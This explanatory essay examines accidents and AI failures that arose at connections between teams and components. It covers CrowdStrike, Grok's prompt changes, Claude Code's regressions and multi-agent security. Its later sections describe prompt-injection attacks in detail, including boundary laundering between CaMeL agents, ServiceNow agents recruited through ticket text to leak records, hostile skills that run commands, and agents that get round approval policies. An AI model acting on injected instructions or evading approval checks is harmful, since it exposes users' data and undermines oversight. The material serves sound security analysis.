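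The mistake was harder to see than it appears from the list. Formatting errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators relied on their own estimates. Even after they began using the file, they could directly measure the spacecraft's motion only along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line.

The operations project lacked two roles that would have covered both sides of the connection: a mission systems engineer to link the spacecraft and ground teams, and a mission assurance manager, who could have checked that the file met its specification. The board also wrote that the navigators "did not show ownership" of a navigation plan they had inherited from the development team. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the board found "little or no ownership" of the mission in JPL's wider organisation until after the loss.

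The orbiter's specification did record the unit, so adding the missing shipping field to the refund shop's message format wouldn't be enough. Someone would also have to check real messages against the format.

### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways changes reached customers. New versions of the program went through extensive internal testing and Microsoft's certification process. Detection rules, which describe suspicious activity, could arrive from the cloud without a new version of the program. CrowdStrike calls these rules "configuration data" and says they aren't code.

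Engineers write the rules by filling in a template. A new template, released in February 2024, defined 21 fields, but the program's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.

One of the two rules released on 19 July required an actual value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the computer crashed too.

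CrowdStrike used a program to check rules before release, but it also relied on the code supplying 21 values. The company had tested the template with 12 automated cases, all using a wildcard in the last field. Several earlier rules had also worked in customers' systems, so the connection looked reliable even though nobody had tested the part that failed.

CrowdStrike's two descriptions of the same mismatch show how hard it can be to blame one side. In *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the program expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests the update was wrong. In the longer analysis, the template called for 21 and the code supplied too few. The company changed both sides by temporarily allowing only wildcards in the 21st field, correcting the code to supply 21 values, and adding a check to stop the program from reading past the end of the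 list.

A prompt edited on a settings page resembles one of these rules. It can change what a live system does without going through the code release process, and such edits have caused failures in AI products. The tests can have the same weakness. If every test order in the refund shop has free delivery, the script subtracts zero each time and passes, so it isn't tested with a real shipping charge until a customer pays one.

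The comparison has limits because a template has a fixed number of fields that a program can count, while most of a prompt's content can't be checked this way. CrowdStrike added such a count to its build process within days. Computer crashes are also obvious, whereas a prompt that no longer fits the agent it connects to may cause small errors that go unnoticed for weeks.

Some of CrowdStrike's other remedies would be easier to apply to prompts. The company now tests every new rule and releases it in stages, starting with a small group of computers. It also lets customers choose when and where to accept updates. The refund shop could try a new prompt on 1% of cases first, whether it classed the prompt as code, configuration or documentation.

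### Which of these connections lacked an owner?

Investigators easily find signs of neglect at the connection that failed because they examine it so closely. They might find equally vague duties at connections that have worked for years. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that aircraft in the Iraq operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. People who worked in the operation had little reason to think that the helicopter arrangements were unusually dangerous.

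Investigators also use judgement in choosing an explanation. An official who took part in the Black Hawk inquiries told GAO that more than 130 separate mistakes were involved. That many mistakes could support a plausible account based on ownership, training or discipline. NASA's procedures defined a root cause as the first action or omission that policy, procedure or individual compliance could have controlled, so its investigators were bound to trace the accident to something people could have controlled.

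In November 1999, the orbiter board wrote that the question "Who's in charge?" kept coming up on the Mars Polar Lander, a sister mission whose team NASA was reorganising after the orbiter's loss. Four months later, the second report used the same question in its account of the orbiter itself. Some of the confusion may therefore have arisen after the accident. The missing systems engineer is better evidence of a gap, because the post was vacant before the accident and that fact doesn't depend on how people remember their roles.

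A fairer test looks only at what the organisation had assigned before the accident.

| Connection | Responsibility before the accident | Did it have an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's seals and the launch review | Project groups assessed the seals, and four levels of review approved each flight | Yes, but the reviewers depended on the groups' own analysis |
| Black Hawk flights and fighter patrols | AWACS controllers had assigned areas, under a joint task force | On paper, but the crew misunderstood who should look after the helicopters |
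| Orbiter's thruster file | Each side had a team, and JPL was responsible for systems engineering | Only in part, because the operations jobs that covered both sides were empty |
| CrowdStrike's template and program code | CrowdStrike names no teams | Unknown |
| Steel plant's signal | Each department thought the other would repair it | No |

Only the broken signal clearly had no owner. Among the larger accidents, the orbiter's loss comes closest to having this problem. JPL was accountable for the mission, but nobody in operations was assigned to make sure the two teams' data agreed. The navigators and spacecraft engineers also failed to communicate, which a systems engineer might have prevented. Challenger is the strongest warning against relying on ownership alone, because responsible people reviewed the problem repeatedly and still approved the flights.

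### When another safeguard makes things worse

A company that adds a check to a connection without an owner may also add risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* founded what Leveson and Dulac (2009) describe as one of two prominent sociological schools of thought on safety. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Alarms, backups and extra checks are also parts of the system, so they can interact with everything else, make the system harder to understand and encourage people to take more risks.

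The Black Hawk accident partly fits this argument. The operation had human, procedural and technical safeguards, including an electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft. The lead pilot briefly received a friendly reply, then got none on two further attempts. Investigators couldn't establish why, so the pilots had little chance of interpreting the result correctly in the air. But they could have flown closer or asked the officer on the AWACS, so complexity didn't make the shooting unavoidable.

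CrowdStrike's rule checker gave false reassurance because it shared the template's mistaken assumption. Perrow's objection fits the orbiter poorly, because the orbiter's team was understaffed and skipped fairly ordinary checks. A safeguard's usefulness seems to depend on whether it relies on the same information as the thing it checks, and on how much else people must maintain to keep it working.

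If the refund shop adds a fifth agent to review refunds before payment, the new agent needs its own prompt, and with an orchestrator the links rise from eight to ten. If that prompt repeats the policy agent's mistake about shipping, the new agent will approve the wrong amounts. The shop could instead have someone in finance compare a weekly sample of completed refunds with what those customers paid, which would reveal the shipping error even if nobody suspected the script.

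## What has gone wrong when prompts were changed in live products?

A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so a bad edit can reach users within minutes. Two companies, xAI and Anthropic, have publicly explained how such changes went wrong. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a programming agent. The main difference between the cases is that the harmful changes at Anthropic went through the normal approval process, whereas at xAI one employee reportedly didn't ask for approval and another change bypassed it.

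### An employee who didn't ask

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

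Babuschkin also wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. This suggests that employees were expected to ask before changing the prompt, but that nothing enforced this. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review. The answer is unclear, because The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that a review before a larger update missed the line. Both accounts could be true if the employee didn't consult anyone about the line and the reviewers then overlooked it among other changes.

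Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users read its prompts. Users did catch the problem, but only after the change had taken effect, and unlike an approver, they had no power to block it.

### A change that went around review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. One user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a baseball player's salary. Both got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

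VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes. The company didn't name the person or explain how the edit got through.

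The prompt therefore officially had an approver, but at least one person could edit it without approval. The refund shop would have the same weakness if its compliance officer had to approve every change to the refund limit but any support manager could save a new limit without that approval.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

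### Old instructions that came back

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers xAI's explanation, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces it at greater length. xAI said it updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and that the update unexpectedly combined the bot's existing instructions with a set the company no longer meant to use.

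xAI's staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt to see what each one does, and blamed three of the old instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

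This failure belongs to the connecting layer more clearly than the two earlier ones, because code elsewhere attached old text to the bot's current prompt without anyone having to edit the prompt itself. The open-source programs that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied assemble prompts from fragments in much the same way. xAI said that it normally tests the bot's system prompt and tools before a release, using a range of X users' personas. It didn't say whether anyone ran these tests on the upstream update, or who was responsible for the old instructions. A company could easily leave such text without an owner, since there seems to be little reason to maintain instructions it no longer uses.

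There are other explanations for the posts. A day or so earlier, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described this change on the morning of 8 July. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 12 July Musk blamed the model itself, although xAI said the cause was independent of the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had spent hours on the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

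All three could have contributed. A model that had learned from extremist text might have produced little of it until it received one instruction that encouraged provocation and another to match the tone of the thread. The ablations are the best evidence for xAI's account, but the company described them without figures.

### Did xAI's remedies hold?

The July failure was an early test of all three promises. The new checks were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but this change came through a code update. The monitoring team didn't end the failure quickly either. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Even if staff noticed them just before noon, Grok kept posting for at least three more hours. The update was live for about 16 hours.

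The software developer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called the company's manual process for updating the repository inadequate and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. An incomplete record may mislead outsiders into thinking they have read everything the model receives.

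xAI did publish some later corrections. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company changed the prompts to address both problems and posted the new wording on GitHub, as Willison (2025) noted on 15 July.

Access to past prompts also makes independent tests possible. Reporters at *The New York Times* gave Grok the system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. These edits seem to have been deliberate, so stricter approval probably wouldn't have stopped them. The test is also limited because the prompts on record may not include everything that other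 code added at the time.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described xAI as regularly releasing the full text of its prompts and listed five groups of them. The same month, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, for instance ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the bot. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions looked straightforward and that the praise began around the time of a model update. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that xAI's prompt repository showed changes from three days earlier, but none that clearly explained the behaviour. One of the changes told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's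 stated beliefs.

xAI may then have stopped publishing. An automated tracker, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, listed the repository's last update as six months old in about May 2026. In April, Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

xAI may have kept its promise of stricter review, since neither the company nor Musk blamed the July or November episode on an employee bypassing review. Another incident, in August 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), came from text that users had planted in their profiles. But outsiders can't see who approves changes at xAI, so they can't confirm that the checks work.

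### Three approved changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness; the models hadn't changed. One change was to a setting, another was to the code that manages the conversation, and the third added a passage to the system prompt. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

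On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it reversed the decision on 7 April. The company had known about the trade-off when it made the change and later decided that it had chosen wrongly.

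The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. To save money and time, Anthropic temporarily stores text that the model has already processed. The stored copy expires after an hour without activity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. Engineers decided to delete old reasoning at that point so that there would be less to process.

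The deletion should have happened once, when the user returned, but the instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning stayed on for the rest of the session, so every later request discarded more. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current step. It kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because each deletion altered the conversation and made the stored copy useless, so a change meant to lower the cost of resuming a session probably raised it.

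Anthropic said the bug was "at the intersection" of Claude Code's management of the conversation, the API (the interface programs use to call the model) and the model's extended thinking. Several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated checks, and staff use of the product all failed to catch it. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Reviewers of a change that affects several components may therefore need to see the code for all of them, although the older model's failure shows that access alone may not be enough.

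Anthropic doesn't say which teams were responsible for these components. The bug could have arisen between components handled by two teams with different managers, or one team could have handled them all.

### The 25-word limit

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so the company released the limits with the model on 16 April.

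While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the system prompt with a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April. It said the limits had damaged coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer who looked only at the limits might have missed the problem.

A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose the refund shop's agents handle 90% of cases correctly, and a new prompt lowers this to 87%. If the shop tested each prompt on a separate sample of 100 cases, chance alone would typically shift the difference by four or five percentage points. The shop would need about 900 cases per prompt before the drop was twice as large as the typical chance variation. It could use fewer if it ran both prompts on the same cases.

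Anthropic may not have removed every instruction of this kind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user who said instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the reversal. This user cited the wording "short and concise", which differs from the two word limits and so may have come from another part of the prompt.

### Why the diagnosis took so long

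Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but didn't resolve all three problems until 20 April. Because the changes affected different groups of users at different times, they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, the company couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

The memory bug was especially hard to reproduce because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them, a change to how the program displays the model's thinking, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It described sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case, but they were normal for some customers. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated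 that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

Users provided some of the most useful evidence. Anthropic credited people who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first. InfoQ considers her findings broadly consistent with the three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of them.

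Anthropic then tightened its controls. It now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file to keep changes meant for one model from affecting others. When a change might make the agent less capable, the company plans to observe it for longer and release it gradually, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules. More employees will also use the public version.

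### What approval did and didn't prevent

The table compares the six changes. The times for Claude Code run from the release of each change to its reversal or repair.

| Change | What happened to approval | Time live | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's search instruction, February 2025 | Employee asked nobody, according to a co-founder | Not stated | Users read the prompt |
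| Grok's political instruction, May 2025 | Someone bypassed code review | Not stated | Users posted odd replies |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Not stated | 16 hours | xAI says it noticed bad replies |
| Claude Code's default effort | Anthropic tested and chose it | 34 days | Users complained |
| Claude Code's memory bug | Passed several reviews and tests | 15 days | Users complained |
| Claude Code's word limits | Passed weeks of tests | 4 days | Wider tests during the investigation |

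The changes Anthropic approved lasted longer than xAI's July failure, probably because their effects were harder to notice and not because review is harmful. Grok's replies were so strange or offensive that anyone could see something was wrong. Anthropic's reviewers would probably have stopped a change with such obvious effects, so the mistakes that reached its customers were subtler.

These cases suggest that prompt changes should require approval, but that approval shouldn't be relied on to catch every problem. Even a quick check by a second person would probably have stopped the February and May edits. But Anthropic had people who could approve changes to Claude Code, test them and answer for the results, and customers still had a worse product for weeks.

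Clear responsibility may have helped Anthropic recover. The company could date each change, connect it to a symptom and reverse it. Someone also had the authority to run ablations on a prompt that had already passed its tests. But xAI also ran ablations in July, despite its weaker record on approval. To trace a fault, a complete history of changes may matter as much as knowing who owns the prompt.

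The companies wrote most of this evidence themselves and had reasons to present their conduct favourably. For instance, blaming one unnamed employee draws attention away from whoever gave that person access. The cases also became public because users noticed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often a prompt change does damage that nobody reports.

They also involve single products, not a network of agents like the refund shop's. The closest comparison is in comments InfoQ collected about Claude Code passing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Users could see these handoffs only in detailed logs. One commenter observed that a person working with the agent can spot a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated chain the drop may not show until three tasks later. The error would then appear in the output of an agent whose own prompt nobody had changed.

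## How does an unowned connection become a security weakness?

The failures at xAI and Anthropic came from changes the companies made themselves. An attacker can cause similar failures by feeding one agent text that a second agent, with more authority, will act on. Each team may have secured its own agent without anyone checking what the two agents can do together.

### Borrowed authority

Security engineers have long called this problem the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it as a case where a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a program that has it (the deputy), and the program uses the privilege as a result. In the classic example, a compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept statistics there. A user who was allowed to run the compiler, but not to change a billing file in that directory, asked it to save debugging output under the billing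 file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

The refund shop could make the same mistake. Suppose a customer, who can't order a payment, submits a complaint that includes a sentence worded like an approval from the compliance team. The intake agent copies the complaint into the shared case file, and the payment agent reads the file and sends the money. The support team may have considered its intake agent harmless because it can't pay anyone, and the payments team may have considered its agent safe because only other agents can reach it. Nobody approves changes to the case file, so nobody had to decide whether customers' own words should reach the payment agent.

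*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from the compiler. A model's decision depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run. Authority passes along a chain of people, companies, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, where it doesn't look like a command. In the paper's worked example, a user lets an orchestrator read an inbox to summarise invoices, and one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the request, because it can check who is calling but has no way to check that the request began in a stranger's email.

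Models may also be more likely to carry out a harmful request when it comes from another agent than when they find it in a document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models, and all of them carried out a harmful request from another agent at least once, while 15 did so when they found the request in a document. However, these were mid-2025 models with minimal security instructions.

### Secure agents, insecure links

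*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that are secure on their own stay secure when connected. The paper uses CaMeL, a defence that divides an agent's work between two models. One plans the steps and sees only the user's request and other trusted information. The other reads emails, database records and similar text but can't choose what the agent does. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan.

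The researchers connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The task was to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outsider as well. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. The orchestrator then included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request from the orchestrator as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the extra email.

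Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. All three agents worked as designed. One reasonably trusted its user, but that user was another agent passing on text from a database. The researchers also show in a formal model that, under mild assumptions, a system of two or more agents can't guarantee that its actions follow only from trusted instructions if any of its tools returns untrusted text. This holds even if each agent gives that guarantee on its own.

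In the researchers' wider tests, protecting the links between agents added little. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% when the links were protected too. Each team could achieve almost all of the improvement alone, so a company with unprotected agents should probably start by protecting each one. The 0.2% may understate the danger from an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it, as the researchers did in their demonstration.

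To close the gap, they gave each link two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The agents then completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. Neither team can make this change alone, because the sender has to separate instructions from data and the receiver has to keep them apart. An owner of the link could require both teams to do so. Without an owner, each team may leave the problem to the other, much as most people who write agentic workflows leave prompt injection to some other part of the system.

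### What OWASP's list covers

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025, it published a list of the ten most critical risks for applications that use agents, with input from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The seventh risk is insecure communication between agents.

Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains in his slides *Agentic Security* that this entry covers messages an attacker can fake, alter or replay. The weakness arises when agents exchange messages without encryption, proof of the sender's identity, or a check on what the message means. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description, and the other agents start sending it instructions. He recommends signing messages and having agents verify each other's identity.

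These measures would stop a fake agent but not boundary laundering. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. In the job-applicant test, the orchestrator did send the request, so its signature would have been valid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an attack can spread from agent to agent without the attacker having access to the channels between them, because the first compromised agent passes the instructions on through its normal messages. Checking what a message means could help, but somebody first has to define what the receiving agent should accept.

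Another entry, on identity and privilege, is closer to the confused deputy. Sotiropoulos describes a programming assistant that holds a powerful credential for a company's code. During a handoff, the credential leaks to an orchestrating agent that should have fewer rights, and an attacker gets that agent to make a private repository public. Both agents' teams could have set the right permissions, and the fault would still lie in the handoff, which passed on the credential.

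There is less evidence of real attacks on communication between agents than of some other risks. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say the ten risks aren't theoretical, but they name a specific incident or published exploit for only six, which don't include communication between agents.

### ServiceNow: whose setting was it?

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and share a task. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, showed how an attacker could abuse this feature.

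Three conditions had to hold, and all of them did by default. The language model had to support agent discovery. The agents had to belong to the same team, and Now Assist grouped them automatically when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be "discoverable", which it became when someone published it.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise this user's ticket, text in the ticket led it to recruit the second agent, which copied a confidential record into the ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the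 test.

The agents could do this because they ran with the privileges of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data outside the company.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options, which he found alarming.

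ServiceNow responded differently to another problem AppOmni discovered in October 2025, which could let an outsider impersonate a user without logging in. It fixed the problem on most of the systems it hosts by 30 October, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The vendor is clearly responsible for a software bug, but it is less obvious who should act when a setting works as intended yet is unsafe in combination with others.

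ServiceNow's 2026 manuals show how many people can be involved. *Implement access control in AI agents* covers identities, roles and access, and *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* covers the screen where chat assistant administrators manage agents. The table combines them with AppOmni's account of the defaults it found in 2025.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents form a team | Agents on the same chat assistant | The customer |
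| Whether an agent is discoverable | Yes, once published | Agent builder in one tool, chat assistant's administrator in another |
| Whose privileges the agent uses | Those of the person or agent that starts it | Whoever configures the agent |
| Which of those privileges it may inherit | Not stated | Agent builder |
| Whether to refuse access unless a rule allows it | Yes on new installations; upgraded ones must opt in | Administrator |

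ServiceNow was responsible for the defaults, and each customer was responsible for deciding whether they suited its own agents. Within a customer's organisation, neither the builder nor the administrator is clearly responsible for the combination of agents. A builder can restrict one agent's privileges but may not know which agents will join its team later. An administrator who adds an agent to a chat assistant may think only about which employees will use it. The manual for the administrator's screen describes "discoverable" as matching an agent to a user's request. If this is the setting AppOmni tested, an administrator could turn it on without realising that it also lets other agents recruit that agent.

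The split is even less clear for ready-made agents like the two in Costello's test, because the vendor also built them. A customer might assume that ServiceNow had already checked which of its own agents could safely work together.

Several ordinary security practices could have prevented the attack. Costello notes that it works only when agents' tools can act without supervision. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode in which a person reviews sensitive actions before agents take them. Requiring a person to approve every change to a record would probably have stopped the copying, if the reviewer read the request carefully. Splitting the agents into smaller teams would have kept the ticket agent from reaching the more powerful one.

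Refusing access by default, the newest protection in the table, wouldn't have helped, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents. ServiceNow warns that customers often confuse rules on who may start an agent with limits on what it can do once it's running.

Someone who owned the team settings could have chosen among these protections and reviewed that choice whenever someone published another agent. But an owner who accepted the defaults without testing them would have changed nothing. AppOmni set up the test itself, so it doesn't show whether ServiceNow's customers had owners for these settings. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* lists the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident. AppOmni used the finding to promote a monitoring product, although most of its advice concerns settings that customers already have.

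### McKinsey: prompts in a vulnerable database

More than 70% of the 43,000 employees at the consulting firm McKinsey use an AI system called Lilli to search the firm's research and analyse documents. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the start-up CodeWall, describes how CodeWall's AI agent got into Lilli's database on 28 February 2026. More than 20 of Lilli's interfaces didn't require a login, and one of them had an SQL injection flaw, a long-known type of bug that lets an outsider's input run as a database command.

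The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which determined how it answered questions, cited sources and refused requests. CodeWall reports that it had write access, so an attacker could have changed these prompts without releasing new code. CodeWall doesn't say that it changed any. It counted 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings, for 12 types of model. A security director quoted by The Stack describes them as 95 writable system prompts, which may overstate the number of prompts.

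CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March and published its account eight days later. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours, but doesn't mention the prompts. An investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

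Both accounts could be accurate, because CodeWall emphasises the data it could reach, while McKinsey addresses the data someone accessed. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, criticises CodeWall for blurring this distinction in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*. CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files, but it published no screenshots or other evidence of whether it had retrieved these records or only counted them. Kiledjian considers the vulnerability credible and the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall sells automated security testing and ended its account with an invitation to potential customers, so it had a commercial reason to make the results sound dramatic.

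Kiledjian calls the case a conventional failure of application security. Requiring a login and handling database queries correctly would have blocked this route to the prompts, whoever owned them. Yet CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. It involved the names of data fields, while most tests concentrate on their values.

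An owner of the prompts probably wouldn't have found the flaw either, but might have asked why the part of Lilli that recorded employees' searches could also change the prompts, and could have had them stored separately. The owner could also have set up an alert for any prompt that no longer matched the approved version. CodeWall argues that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian replies that this depends on how a company records changes to its database, and even a complete record is useful only if someone checks it.

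Neither company says who maintained Lilli's prompts, so the case isn't evidence that they had no owner. It does show that a prompt's security can depend on a component its owner may know little about. In the refund shop, the compliance team could review every word of the policy agent's prompt and still not know that a flaw in the order-search page let outsiders edit the prompt.

### Instructions and tools from other organisations

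A company that reuses outsiders' work may also give them influence over its agents. Many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested what an attacker could do by controlling a skill's content and found 104 vulnerabilities across 11 agents. Forty-nine let the attacker run commands on the user's computer, 27 exposed files and 22 let the attacker change files. The remaining six involved network requests or inserted code.

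This is another version of the confused deputy problem. The person who writes a skill has no access to the user's computer, but the agent that follows the skill does.

Eight of the agents had approval settings that could require a person's consent, and these covered 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. The settings blocked 58, or about 56% of all 104, but the other 31 remained exploitable. In some of those cases, the policy left out the operation the attacker used. In others, the agent carried out the action by a route that bypassed the policy.

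An owner at the company could close the first kind of gap by deciding which operations need approval and keeping the list up to date. The second is a defect that only the agent's developers can repair. Ordinary precautions, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, would limit the damage in both cases. The researchers created the hostile content for their tests, so the results don't show how common such skills are.

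A company can also install a whole agent from another organisation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which a third-party search agent could get a separate agent to unlock the doors. Whoever installs the search agent can't see its system prompt, so they can't check it for hostile instructions. Reading the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the researchers found that hostile text in a search result could have the same effect on an agent whose prompt is harmless.

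The person to ask about this combination is whoever connected the search agent to the lock agent. They can't review the prompt, but they can decide whether a search ever needs to open a door. If it doesn't, they can remove the link or require the resident's confirmation.

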